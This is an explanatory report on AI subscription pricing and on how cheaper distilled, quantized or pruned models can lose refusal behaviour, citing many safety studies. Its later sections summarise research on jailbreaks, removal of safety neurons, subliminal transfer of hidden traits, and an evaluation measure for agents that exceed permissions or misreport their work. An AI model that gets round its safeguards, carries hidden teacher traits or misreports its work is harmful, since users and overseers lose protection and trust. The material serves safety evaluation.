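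Ultrafast uses a Pro 500 subscriber's allowance at eight times the standard rate, but once the allowance runs out, it uses purchased credits at only six times the standard rate. The two multiples can't both equal the ratio of Ultrafast's serving cost to the standard cost, though both may be high enough to cover the cost of serving Ultrafast. Suppose a standard request costs OpenAI $1 to serve and sells for $1.50 in credits, while an Ultrafast request costs $8 to serve. At six times the standard credit price, the Ultrafast request brings in $9, which is $1 more than it costs.

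At launch, Pro 100 and Pro 200 subscribers couldn't use Ultrafast even if they bought credits. A request from a Pro 200 subscriber presumably needs the same hardware as one from a Pro 500 subscriber, so cost per request doesn't explain the difference. A shortage of Cerebras chips might explain it, because OpenAI has to exclude some subscribers and a higher monthly fee is one way to decide who gets access. If the chips became plentiful and OpenAI kept the rule, the rule's purpose would be to sell Pro 500 subscriptions.

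A speed tier can both cost less to serve and increase profit. McDougall and Sankaralingam estimate that a seller with two hardware tiers earns 26–66% more than with the best single tier when hardware costs are a large part of what a request is worth. When requests are worth far more than the hardware costs, and newer chips are faster at only a modest extra cost, everyone prefers the fast tier and a single tier is enough. They calibrated their economic model to two generations of Nvidia chips, not to any provider's accounts.

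### The price of a finished task

Comparing token prices can easily give the wrong answer to the third question, about price and cost gaps, because models differ greatly in how many tokens they use to finish a task. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which tested language models on a graduate economics exam, found such a difference in a small pilot. The Claude Opus models had a high token price but wrote about 700 tokens per answer, while Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent had a low token price and wrote more than 10,000. Grok's token price would have had to be about one-fourteenth of Opus's for their answers to cost the same.

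The FrontierCode 2.0 results that Franzen reports show the same thing among Anthropic's own models. Opus 5.5 at Max scored nearly the same as Fable 5.2 at High but cost almost twice as much per task, despite its lower token prices. If both models used the same mix of token types, Opus must have used between 1.9 and 3.8 times as many tokens. The range is wide because text that the provider has kept from an earlier request costs $0.20 per million tokens on both models, and the share of such text isn't known.

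That text can add a lot to the bill because an AI agent on a long job repeatedly rereads its earlier work. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it kept the main token prices the same but cut the price of reusing processed text by 75%, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*. Rereading 100,000 tokens 50 times would have cost $5 before the cut and $1.25 after it.

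An average cost per attempt also doesn't account for failures. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) instead divides the total cost by the number of correct results. Anthropic reports a FrontierCode score of 45.5% for Opus 5.5. The figures below assume that this is roughly the share of tasks completed and that Fable at High did equally well. The last row adds a hypothetical $20 for a person to check each attempt.

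| | Fable 5.2, High | Opus 5.5, Max |
|---|---|---|
| Output price per million tokens | $40 | $20 |
| Cost per attempt | $6.72 | $12.82 |
| Cost per completed task | $15 | $28 |
| Cost per completed task, with checking | $59 | $72 |

Checking can change which model is cheapest. A small model that cost 50 cents an attempt and succeeded a fifth of the time would cost $2.50 per completed task, far less than either of the other models. Including the cost of checking would raise that to $102.50.

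The comparison between Fable and Opus comes from one benchmark of difficult programming work, with Opus at its most expensive setting. Anthropic recommends starting with Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding and office work. On an easy task neither model needs many tokens, so the one with the lower token price is more likely to cost less overall. A buyer should run both models several times on a sample of its own tasks, because the cost of the same request varies between runs.

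The result also complicates the argument that cheaper tiers offer weaker models to save on serving costs. If Anthropic's serving costs are proportional to its prices, a hard coding task costs less to run on Fable at High than on Opus at Max. Keeping subscribers on Opus, the weaker model, would then save nothing on those tasks, though it could still save a lot on the simpler requests that make up much of ordinary use.

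### Evidence that computing capacity is short

Anthropic's limit on Fable is the best documented case of a limit that the provider linked to capacity. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it included the model in its paid subscriptions until 22 June. After that, subscribers would have to buy usage credits to use it, until Anthropic had enough capacity to make it a standard part of the plans again. Developers who paid by the token had full access from the first day. Anthropic was therefore rationing the use that brought in no extra money. A company short of chips would do this, but so would a company that simply wanted more revenue from its best model.

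Anthropic changed course on July 20 and began including Fable 5 in Max and premium Team plans, for up to half of the usage limit. Subscribers on the $20 plan still needed credits, and received a one-time grant of $100 in credits. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, accepts that concern about capacity led to the original plan. He thinks competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and perhaps from the Chinese model Kimi 3, made that plan untenable, since few people would pay $100 or $200 a month for a subscription without Anthropic's best model. If he is right, the shortage was real, but Anthropic had some choice about which customers it affected.

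The same rule now covers Fable 5.1 and 5.2, which suggests that it has become more than an emergency measure. Anthropic also gave subscribers on eligible paid plans extra Fable use for a limited time after 5.2 launched, when interest in the new model was presumably high. That offer would have been odd if there had been a severe shortage in November.

Limits on large customers are stronger evidence of a real shortage, because a seller trying to get more money would raise the price rather than refuse the order. Huxiu's *AI大厂，正在互相设防* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet on how large AI companies restrict one another, summarises reports by the Financial Times and Reuters on Google and Meta. Around March 2026, Meta wanted to buy more use of Google's Gemini models than Google could supply. The shortage delayed some of Meta's internal projects, and Meta told its staff to use tokens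 more efficiently. Other Google customers were also affected, though less. Meta competes with Google in AI, so Google may have been more willing to limit it, but the reports attribute the limit to capacity.

Costs were rising as well. Huxiu cites a Morgan Stanley estimate from June that memory chip prices had risen about sixfold in a year. That makes it more credible that a provider would economise on its cheapest plans, but it doesn't show by how much.

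### What only the provider's accounts can settle

Outsiders can answer the first question fairly well and collect dated evidence on the fourth. For the second and third, they need figures that OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish. A regulator that can demand these figures should ask for the chip time per finished task on each tier, the hours each week when the chips are at full capacity, and how many subscribers each plan has and how much they typically use it.

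With these figures it could estimate the monthly cost per subscriber of giving ChatGPT Go users the Plus models at their current level of use. A cost of $15 would fully explain the $12 price gap between the plans, but if the cost were $2, most of the gap would go toward profit or training.

Even with full accounts, separating those last two takes judgment. When a provider uses its flagship model to help build smaller ones, the cost of training the flagship is shared, and no single rule determines how much of it to assign to each tier. A provider could assign nearly all of it to the top tier and report almost no markup there. The second question is therefore more useful to a regulator than the third, because the cost of lifting a limit doesn't depend on how the provider divides up past spending.

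### How rivals limit weakening

A provider can weaken its cheap tier only to the extent that its customers have no better alternative. According to the Toulouse School of Economics, the token-budget theory predicts that when a cheap open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, enters the market, users who place a low value on AI will switch to it and those who value AI highly will stay with the premium model. The theory also predicts that the provider will cut its mid-range prices to keep the users in between, who might otherwise leave or split their work between the two models.

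The earlier example with two types of user shows why a rival's quality matters. The weakened version had a quality of 4.67 and sold for 28. Suppose competing companies host an open-weight model of quality 3 and charge its serving cost, 4.5. A low user gains 13.5 from it, so the provider has to cut both its prices by 13.5, but it has no reason to improve the weakened version. Suppose instead that the open-weight model has quality 5 and costs 12.5. A low user then gains 17.5, and the provider could match that with its weakened version only by charging 10.5, which is less than the 10.89 it costs to serve. It has to either raise the quality to 5, where it makes no profit on these users, or lose them.

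The relevant lag is therefore between open-weight models and the cheap tier. In December 2026 the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. But ChatGPT's free plan runs the smallest model in a family already on sale in July, so an open-weight model could trail the flagship and still match or beat what free users get. Someone has to pay to run the open-weight model, though, while ChatGPT Free costs users nothing.

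Evidence from actual use broadly fits the prediction. *State of AI* (2026) analysed 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many companies' models. Closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic were expensive and heavily used, while open ones such as DeepSeek and Qwen handled large volumes of work at low prices. Some demand stayed with the expensive models despite very large price differences. The study covers developers who had already chosen a service that makes switching easy, so ordinary subscribers probably switch even less.

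Open-weight models can also hold prices down for people who never use them. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, which performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o at roughly a twentieth of the price, and cites industry reports that DeepSeek's model then set the level of API prices in China. The same paper predicts that providers will protect their margins through the tools built around a model and the memory it keeps of a user's work. A developer can change models by editing a few lines of code, but someone who leaves ChatGPT after two years of conversations could lose what it remembers from them.

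Resale also limits a provider's pricing. In the token version of the earlier example, the large plan offered 100 tokens for 81.33 and the small one 21.8 tokens for 28. A reseller could buy the large plan, split it into four plans of 25 tokens and break even at 20.33 each, so nobody would buy the provider's small plan. OpenAI's terms for ChatGPT Pro prohibit reselling access and sharing an account. But resale through the API is an established business, and Quora's Poe offers monthly budgets much like GitHub Copilot's. If a provider held its best model back from a $20 plan, such a service could sell people small amounts of it, at prices starting from the API rate.

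The last limit exists because rivals use a flagship's answers to train their own models, a form of distillation that providers try to stop. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to develop competing ones. According to Huxiu's summary of a Reuters report, Anthropic alleged to US senators that operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba had used nearly 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June 2026. If the figures are right, each account averaged about 26 exchanges a day, no more than a busy ordinary user might have, so a tighter usage cap would have hurt genuine customers before it stopped the copying.

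When Fable 5's filters linked a request to distillation, Anthropic passed it to the weaker Opus 4.8. This kind of restriction saves little computing and isn't meant to sell a more expensive plan, so someone applying the four questions could mistake it for deliberate weakening. But it does protect the flagship's price, because a rival that copies enough of the model's ability can offer something similar for less, and the provider then has to improve its cheaper tiers or cut their prices.

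## How a cheaper model is made and what it inherits

AI companies also use distillation on their own models, training a smaller model (the student) to reproduce the behaviour of a larger one (the teacher). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes this as a cost-effective way to transfer skills. A company can also make an existing model cheaper to run without a teacher. Quantization stores the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) less precisely, and pruning removes some of them. Developers usually check how much ability the model keeps after these changes, but they check less often whether it still refuses dangerous requests.

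Providers seldom disclose whether a cheaper model was distilled, so outsiders generally can't tell how a model like Luna or Haiku was made. Google's open Gemma models are an exception. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) cites them as an example of training smaller models on a larger teacher's probabilities. Nearly all the experiments below produced open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. They show what can go wrong, but not how often it does in commercial products, whose makers may add safety training that these experiments left out.

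### Training on a teacher's answers

The simplest method is to collect the teacher's answers to many prompts and train the student to predict them one token at a time. Training adjusts the student to reduce a number called the loss, which for each token is −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher wrote. The loss is 0.36 if that probability was 70% and 0.01 if it was 99%.

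When the teacher refuses a request, the student's training data includes the wording of the refusal, but not how close the teacher came to answering or any private reasoning that led to the refusal. If the prompts include no dangerous requests, the student gets no direct training in refusing them.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, tried to use this method to make models safer. They gave the teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, about 28,000 jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards) in ten languages and trained three open models on its replies. They then tested the students on 3,150 other harmful prompts and used GPT-4o to judge the answers. The table shows the share of prompts that produced an unsafe answer.

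| Model | Before | Trained on all of o1-mini's answers | Trained on its simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (teacher) | 3.1% | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |

The middle column shows one representative run. Over several runs, Qwen averaged 8.6% and Gemma 19.7%, while Llama's increase was too small to distinguish from chance. Three larger students, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, also got worse, by 0.9 to 8.4 percentage points.

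The last column suggests an explanation. Another model classed about a third of o1-mini's safe answers as "boundary" answers, such as careful discussions of controversial history or of a risky roleplay, rather than plain refusals. A student that copies these answers may learn to engage with dangerous subjects without learning the judgement that kept the teacher's answers harmless. When Zhang and colleagues removed the boundary answers from the training data, Qwen and Llama became safer than they had been before any training. But the test contained only harmful prompts, so it can't show whether these students also began refusing harmless ones.

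Llama still got worse at maths when the boundary answers were removed. Its score on school maths problems fell from 70% to 63% after training on all the answers, and to 61% after training on the simple refusals alone. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the damage to forgetting, in which training on a narrow task overwrites what a model learned earlier.

### Training on a teacher's probabilities

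A provider that distils its own flagship can use the probability the flagship gave to every possible next token, as well as the text of its answers. OpenAI didn't expose these probabilities for o1-mini, so Zhang and colleagues couldn't use them.

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, give a typical loss function:

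L = (1 − α) × L(answers) + α × L(teacher)

L(answers) is the loss from the previous method, applied to the reference answers in the training data. L(teacher) measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. At each position it equals Σ p(v) log[p(v)/q(v)], summed over every token v in the vocabulary, where p is the teacher's probability and q the student's. This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. The weight α sets how much L(teacher) counts, and Budathoki and colleagues set it to one half.

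Suppose that after a dangerous request the teacher gives "Sorry" a probability of 98% and "Sure" 2%, while the student gives them 70% and 30%. The part of the loss that compares the student with the teacher is 0.28, and training pushes the student towards the teacher's higher probability of refusing. Training on a request for a soup recipe teaches the student almost nothing about refusals.

Budathoki and colleagues took three students that already refused most harmful requests and distilled each from a larger model in its own family, using 15,000 instructions, all of them ordinary ones like the soup recipe. They did this once in the chat format, which marks where the user's and assistant's turns begin, and once in plain text. The table shows the share of harmful requests each student complied with on the test where its safety fell most.

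| Student and teacher | Test | Before | Chat format | Plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3B from 8B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 39.8% | 29.8% |
| Gemma, 2B from 9B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 51.4% | 19.2% |
| Qwen, 3B from 7B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 30.8% | 17.8% |

Their explanation is that a model ties its refusals to the chat markers, so further training with those markers disturbs them. Measurements inside the models fit this explanation. Earlier research found a "refusal direction", a pattern of internal activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Plain-text training left this pattern nearly unchanged, with a similarity to the original of at least 0.97 (1 means identical), while chat training reduced the similarity to between 0.53 and 0.75.

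Training on plain text is still a doubtful remedy. It improved Gemma's ordinary answers much less than chat training did, and its protection depended on the prompt format. Without chat markers in the HarmBench prompts, the Gemma student trained on plain text complied with 34.8% of requests, more than the chat-trained student (27.6%) and about twice as many as the original (17.8%). A provider can enforce the chat format in its own app, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can format the input however they like.

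The teacher may not account for most of the increase either. Ordinary training on the same instructions in chat format, without a teacher, raised Qwen's rate to 31.9% and Gemma's to 53.2%, slightly above the distilled versions. For these two, continuing to train a finished model on harmless material seems to have been enough to raise the rate. Llama's rate, however, reached only 22.5% without a teacher, compared with 39.8% with one.

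### Grading the student's own text

In on-policy distillation, unlike the two methods so far, the student learns from text it generates itself. The teacher supplies its next-token probabilities at every position in the student's answer. The usual loss swaps the roles of the student's distribution q and the teacher's distribution p: Σ q(v) log[q(v)/p(v)], summed over the vocabulary and then over the positions in the answer.

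In the earlier example, this reversed loss is 0.58 instead of 0.28. The formula weights each token by how likely the student is to write it, so the student's 30% on "Sure" now contributes 0.81, partly offset by a negative term for "Sorry". The larger benefit comes later in the answer, for example when the student has already written "Sure, here are the steps". A careful teacher would never start that way, so its answers contain no example of how to recover. On-policy training can teach the student to stop at that point, if the training prompts include dangerous requests and the teacher would itself stop.

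*Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether safety acquired in this way lasts when the student is trained further. The researchers' best teacher, SafeLM, had learned from rewritten web pages, refusals and moral lessons during pretraining, the long first stage of learning from large amounts of text. Most models get their safety training only after that stage. The student was an ordinary model of the same size, 1.7 billion parameters. The researchers used several methods to make it safe, then trained each resulting version on school maths problems and measured how often it gave harmful answers.

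| How the model was made safe | Before maths training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training, no teacher | 2.6% | 14.2% |
| Ordinary teacher grading the student's text | 1.8% | 15.8% |
| Safety-pretrained teacher, training on the teacher's text | 0.3% | 15.5% |
| Safety-pretrained teacher grading the student's text | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| The safety-pretrained model itself | 0.2% | 0.8% |

All five looked safe before the maths training, so a developer who tested them only at that stage would have missed the difference. The student's rate stayed near 5% only with both a safety-pretrained teacher and on-policy grading.

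This is weaker support for ordinary distillation from a flagship model to a cheaper one than it may seem. Shang and colleagues used only one safety-pretrained teacher, which was no larger than its students and much less capable. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama student, the rate after maths training fell only from 16.7% to 11.9%. When at least a fifth of the later training data was harmful, the advantage over ordinary safety training disappeared.

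On-policy distillation can also work with very little data. In *SafeSteer* (2026), Li, An and colleagues made each model its own teacher by strengthening its refusal direction until it refused every request, even harmless ones. They then trained a normal copy on 100 harmful prompts, adjusting only the 50 tokens most closely linked to refusing. Qwen2.5-7B's average rate of harmful answers fell from 4.6% to 1.5%, with almost no change in general ability. Llama-3-8B's rate fell only from 3.8% to 3.5%.

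In *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), distillation from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 without on-policy correction cut a student model's adversarial robustness score from 56.9 to 2.6. This score measures accuracy on reworded questions about sentiment, paraphrase and logic, not refusals. Most such questions have two or three possible answers, so random guessing would score far above 2.6. The student probably failed to give a usable answer most of the time. That would be a serious loss of reliability, but it provides little evidence about policy compliance.

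### Choosing a teacher

A provider's safest and most capable model may not be the best teacher for a much smaller one. In *EASE*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) taught a Qwen model of 1.5 billion parameters to reason about safety rules before answering. The model learned better from smaller reasoning models than from larger ones, perhaps because it was too small to follow the more complex reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter teacher was too small, though. It sometimes gave harmful answers, and its student did badly even after the researchers filtered those answers out. They settled on a teacher with 14 billion parameters.

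*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) compared seven teachers and six students and didn't find the pattern that Shi and colleagues had reported. Larger teachers gave safer answers, but their students' safety didn't consistently rise or fall with the teacher's size. Shi and colleagues had used one student and 250 test prompts, so their result may not apply to other teacher-student pairs. Small teachers did clearly reduce their students' general performance. A Qwen student with 14 billion parameters lost about half its score on general tasks after learning from a teacher with 1.5 billion.

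Pathmanathan and Huang also found that when a student answered unsafely, its internal state was closer to that of the model it had been before distillation. It had learned to reason like the teacher while keeping some of its old behaviour. The researchers had each student write eight answers and chose the one least like the original model's. This reduced successful attacks by 28–35% on three tests, but lowered scores by 8% in maths and 11% in general knowledge. Writing eight answers to every request would also use up much of the money a provider saves by running a small model.

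Safety reasoning also uses tokens. Shi and colleagues trained their student models to reason only about prompts that resembled difficult jailbreaks. This removed up to 90% of the extra computing needed by a model that reasons about every prompt, which could make safety reasoning affordable on a free or low-cost tier.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student model can also pick up traits that don't appear in its training text. Tang and colleagues describe an experiment by Cloud and colleagues in which a teacher model with a strong liking for a particular animal wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed any reference to the animal and trained a student on what was left, and the student began to prefer the animal too. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning and, according to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o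 and GPT-4.1 models and in an open Qwen model.

Their explanation is that when two models start with the same parameters, training one to match the other on any output also tends to bring them closer on everything else. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that developers often start a student from parameters derived from its teacher, so this could affect cheaper versions of a flagship.

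Researchers disagree about how closely related the models have to be. Tang and colleagues trained thousands of very small student models with many settings. They counted how many came to prefer the animal their teacher preferred more strongly than did any comparison student, whose teacher had no such preference.

| Relation between teacher and student | Students above every comparison | Typical gain among those students |
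|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35 points |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 2 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

By contrast, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models for cats, dogs or tigers. Both results can be right, because Tang and colleagues designed their study to detect a small effect in a minority of students, which a test of one pair of models and three animals could easily miss. They also dispute that the effect depends on LoRA, a training method that uses less compute by adjusting a small add-on instead of the whole model, because they saw the effect when they trained every parameter.

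These experiments don't show that a willingness to help build weapons passes from teacher to student as easily as a preference for owls. They do show that deleting harmful text from the teacher's output doesn't guarantee a student free of the teacher's unwanted traits. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes one possible defence, which is to leave out of training the few tokens where teachers with different traits would have written different things. Earlier research found that the effect depends on these tokens and that leaving them out mostly removes it. Tang and colleagues found that on-policy distillation also passes on preferences, and with less training, so it isn't a defence.

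### Rounding and removing parameters

Basic quantization shrinks a model by rounding its parameters, without further training. A model normally stores each parameter in 16 bits, and a 4-bit version rounds it to one of 16 values. If those values are 0.1 apart, 0.337 becomes 0.3. An 8-billion-parameter model shrinks from 16 gigabytes to about 4.5, including the scaling factors needed to convert the rounded values back to approximate parameters. The smaller model inherits everything in approximate form, including the original's refusals, but basic quantization includes no test of whether those refusals still work.

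Quantizing a model to 4 bits can weaken its safety behaviour or make it more cautious. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared three small models with their 4-bit copies. When given the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the original. Llama-3.2-3B became more cautious. Its compliance with 400 jailbreak prompts fell from 45.0% to 34.8%, but it also refused more harmless requests that were worded like jailbreaks. The third model showed no significant change, and neither did any of the 8-bit copies.

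Kaya then added random errors of the same size as the rounding errors. On average, the random errors changed almost nothing, so the shifts came from the exact pattern of rounding. Another common 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, caused no shift in either Qwen or Llama. So a developer can't infer a copy's safety from the number of bits.

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, found much larger losses. He examined 51 combinations of model and format, using models of up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine combinations, refusals fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while a standard measure of answer quality stayed within two points of the original or improved. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two widely used 4-bit methods. In the worst case, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, refusals fell by 68 points while the quality score rose by 8.

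These results partly conflict, even on the same model. Llama-3.2-3B refused more often in Kaya's default 4-bit format, but its refusal rate fell by 21 to 23 points in Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ versions. Different rounding methods and prompts could both explain this. Kadadekar mainly counted refusals of plainly harmful requests, while Kaya's Llama result came from disguised ones.

Pruning removes parameters instead of rounding them. A common approach deletes those closest to zero, or those that contribute least to predicting ordinary text. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) explains that this risks deleting the parameters behind refusals. Refusals matter for only a small share of the text that a model predicts, so the method may treat those parameters as unimportant. The model can still write fluently without them.

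A model's safety can also depend on a small number of its parts. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, cite research in which removing a few safety-related neurons, the model's basic computing units, greatly weakened its refusals. The removal was a deliberate attack, and ordinary pruning might leave those neurons in place. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko trained models to rely less on any small group of components, which reduced the success of some attacks by up to 90%. Another option is to identify the important parts and exclude them from pruning. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) did this in three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters at a pruning ratio of 0.3, and refusal rates were up to 50% higher than with a standard method that used the same amount of computation.

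### Why the distillation results disagree

Distillation made student models safer in some of these studies and less safe in others. Much of the difference comes from the training data and what the students could do before distillation.

| Study | Safety examples in the training data | Student at the start | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | All jailbreaks, many with nuanced answers | Already refused most harmful requests | Worse in two of three students |
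| Budathoki and colleagues | None | Already refused most | Worse on most tests |
| Shang and colleagues | Many, mixed with ordinary instructions | No safety training | Good at first, lasting with one method |
| Li and colleagues | 100 harmful prompts | Already refused most | Better, mainly in Qwen models |

A student model that already refuses harmful requests can lose that behavior when it is trained on ordinary instructions. A student with no safety training can only get better at refusing, so the method that works best for it may not be the best for a finished chat model. The percentages from different studies also aren't directly comparable, because the tests and the judges differ.

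Zhang and Li are the hardest pair to reconcile because both trained students that already refused most harmful requests, and both used only prompts meant to test safety. But their teachers behaved very differently. Li's teacher refused everything and corrected the student's own text, while Zhang's teacher, o1-mini, often answered with care. Training on o1-mini's simple refusals gave better results, which suggests that clear examples matter more than the teacher's overall safety score.

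### A developer's choices and the warning signs

A developer first has to choose the model's size. Deniz and colleagues found that Qwen3.5 models gained 14 points on a combined score for safety, security and privacy between 0.8 and 4 billion parameters, but only 3 more by 27 billion. Above about 4 billion, how the model was trained mattered more than its size. Shrinking a model below that size may save money but reduce safety more than shrinking it from 27 billion to 4 billion.

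The training data should include harmful requests with clear refusals. It also needs harmless requests that look dangerous, so that the student doesn't learn to refuse those too. A provider that controls the teacher can add on-policy grading, which takes more computing during training because the student has to write new answers as it learns.

*On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) proposes using two teachers to repair a student that has already lost some of its safety. The original, safer model teaches the student on harmful prompts, and the version trained for the job teaches it on everything else. This should preserve the new skills better than starting again, but the developer has to keep the original model and run both teachers during the repair.

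8-bit quantization was the safer choice in both studies, but it needs nearly twice the memory of 4-bit. Whatever the format, the final tests should use the exact version that customers will get, after any rounding or pruning.

Several signs suggest that a cheaper model has lost some of its safety:

- Refusals fall while quality holds. Kadadekar flagged any version whose refusals dropped by at least 10 points while quality stayed within 2.
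- Refusals become longer and begin in more varied ways. A screening score based on these changes caught all ten of Kadadekar's dangerous or nearly dangerous versions, but he built it from the same data.
- The same harmful prompt gets a refusal on one attempt and an answer on the next. Pathmanathan and Huang found many such cases among their students.
- Safety depends on the language, the chat markers or the first few words of the answer.
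- A short round of harmless training, like Shang's maths problems, causes a sharp rise in harmful answers.

One changed answer isn't enough evidence that a cheaper copy is less safe than the original model. In Kaya's 8-bit copies, answers to up to 10% of prompts changed from safe to harmful or back, yet the overall rates of harmful answers hardly changed. A developer should run the same large set of prompts on both versions and compare how many harmful answers each gives.

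Inspecting a model's internals doesn't reliably show whether it has become less safe, either. The refusal direction shifted when Budathoki's student models became less safe, but in Kadadekar's quantized models it stayed at least 97% similar to the original even where refusals had collapsed.

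## Testing whether the cheaper model is as safe as the flagship

Laboratory studies have found that some small models kept their answer quality but stopped refusing harmful requests, so a good quality score is poor evidence of safety. A buyer who wants to know whether a cheaper plan is as safe as a more expensive one has to compare the two models directly. The comparison has to measure different aspects of safety separately, because OpenAI's own results show a cheaper model matching a stronger one on some measures and falling well behind on others.

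### A plan with four measures

| Measure | What to count | What to check alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | Answers that break the provider's rules, by subject | Refusals of harmless requests on the same subjects |
| Resistance to manipulation | Rule-breaking answers when someone is trying to get round the safeguards | Refusals of harmless requests that look similar |
| Reliability | Answers with a factual error; scores on medical, legal and other expert tasks | Length of answers, and how often the model declines |
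| Conduct as an agent | Runs in which the model damages data, exceeds its permissions or misreports its work | Whether it finished the task |

The last column is needed because a model can score perfectly on compliance by refusing every request, and an agent can avoid deleting files by doing nothing. Deniz and colleagues tested 121 models and found that those more resistant to jailbreaks tended to refuse more harmless requests (a correlation of 0.39).

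Evaluators should report results separately for each measure and subject, because a single safety score would hide large differences. When Deniz and colleagues reranked their top 15 models for six kinds of user, such as a hospital or a programming team, 27% of the pairwise orderings reversed. In their jailbreak tests, a model's best and worst categories differed by an average of 47 points.

Each measure also needs two runs, one on the bare model and one on the product as served, with its filters, default settings and any switching between models. Suppose two bare models each give a forbidden answer to 4% of dangerous prompts. If the flagship's filters catch 80% of those answers and the cheaper model's catch 60%, users will see failure rates of 0.8% and 1.6%. Only the product runs would reveal this difference, and comparing them with the bare-model runs would show that it came from the filters.

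Providers can test a model both with and without its filters. Outsiders usually can't switch the filters off, so they test the product with them on, as Deniz and colleagues did. OpenAI runs its main compliance tests without filters, and the results don't always match real use. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol stayed within the rules in 90.1% of replies, down from 96.7% for the model it replaced. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card (safety report) for that version, notes that a trial with real users showed no such increase in bad answers. OpenAI was still investigating why.

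### Compliance and reliability at OpenAI

The August card is unusually useful for comparing the safety of tiers because it covers the two models OpenAI was about to give to different groups of customers. The compliance figures below measure how often each model followed OpenAI's rules on difficult prompts based on real conversations.

| Test | Sol (Plus, Pro) | Luna (Free, Go) |
|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 95.9% | 95.7% |
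| Nonviolent wrongdoing | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Self-harm | 93.4% | 93.2% |
| Extremism | 90.6% | 92.5% |
| Sexual content | 91.4% | 97.4% |
| Gore | 76.5% | 86.5% |
| Severe biological requests | 95.4% | 93.7% |
| HealthBench (score out of 100) | 55.0 | 53.3 |
| HealthBench Professional (score out of 100) | 54.0 | 44.1 |

Luna's compliance scores are close to Sol's and sometimes higher. The two also scored within 1.3 points of each other on all six tests of how they treat users under 18. OpenAI chose these prompts because earlier models had handled them badly, so the failure rates are much higher than in ordinary use. Some of the gaps may also not affect users. OpenAI separately filters graphic sexual content, which could remove much of Sol's disadvantage in that category.

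Luna's weakness is reliability, especially in expert work. It scored less than two points below the flagship on HealthBench, which tests general health conversations, but almost ten points below it on HealthBench Professional, which covers tasks that clinicians bring to a chatbot. A patient on the free plan who asks about a common symptom may lose little, but a nurse using the same plan to check a treatment is worse off than a colleague on Plus.

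OpenAI also compared factual errors by Luna and Sol with those of GPT-5.5 Instant, the previous model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026) reports that on financial, medical and legal questions, answers with at least one error were 62% less common with Luna and 68% less common with Sol. That leaves 38 such answers from Luna for every 32 from Sol, or about a fifth more. The gap was wider on two other sets of conversations, one fact-heavy and one in which users had reported mistakes. OpenAI puts the reduction there at roughly 30% for Luna and 60% for Sol, which would leave Luna with about 75% more errors than Sol.

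Free users gained from the change, since Luna beat GPT-5.5 Instant on every health test. A provider can therefore truthfully say that its free tier has become safer even as the gap between its free and paid tiers grows. An evaluator should report how the free model compares with both its predecessor and the paid model.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) covers the versions that still ran in Work and Codex in August and includes the middle model, Terra. Its compliance results have the same pattern. Luna did at least slightly better than Sol in six of eight categories, but it scored 58.5% on gore, compared with Sol's 70.8%. On HealthBench Professional, scores rose with price, from 55.7 for Luna to 57.7 for Terra and 60.5 for Sol.

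The newer GPT-6 models narrow the health gap. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which added a section on GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September, reports HealthBench Professional scores of 60.8 for both Sol and Luna and 64.7 for Astra. People still using GPT-5.6 Luna don't benefit from this improvement.

### Resistance to manipulation

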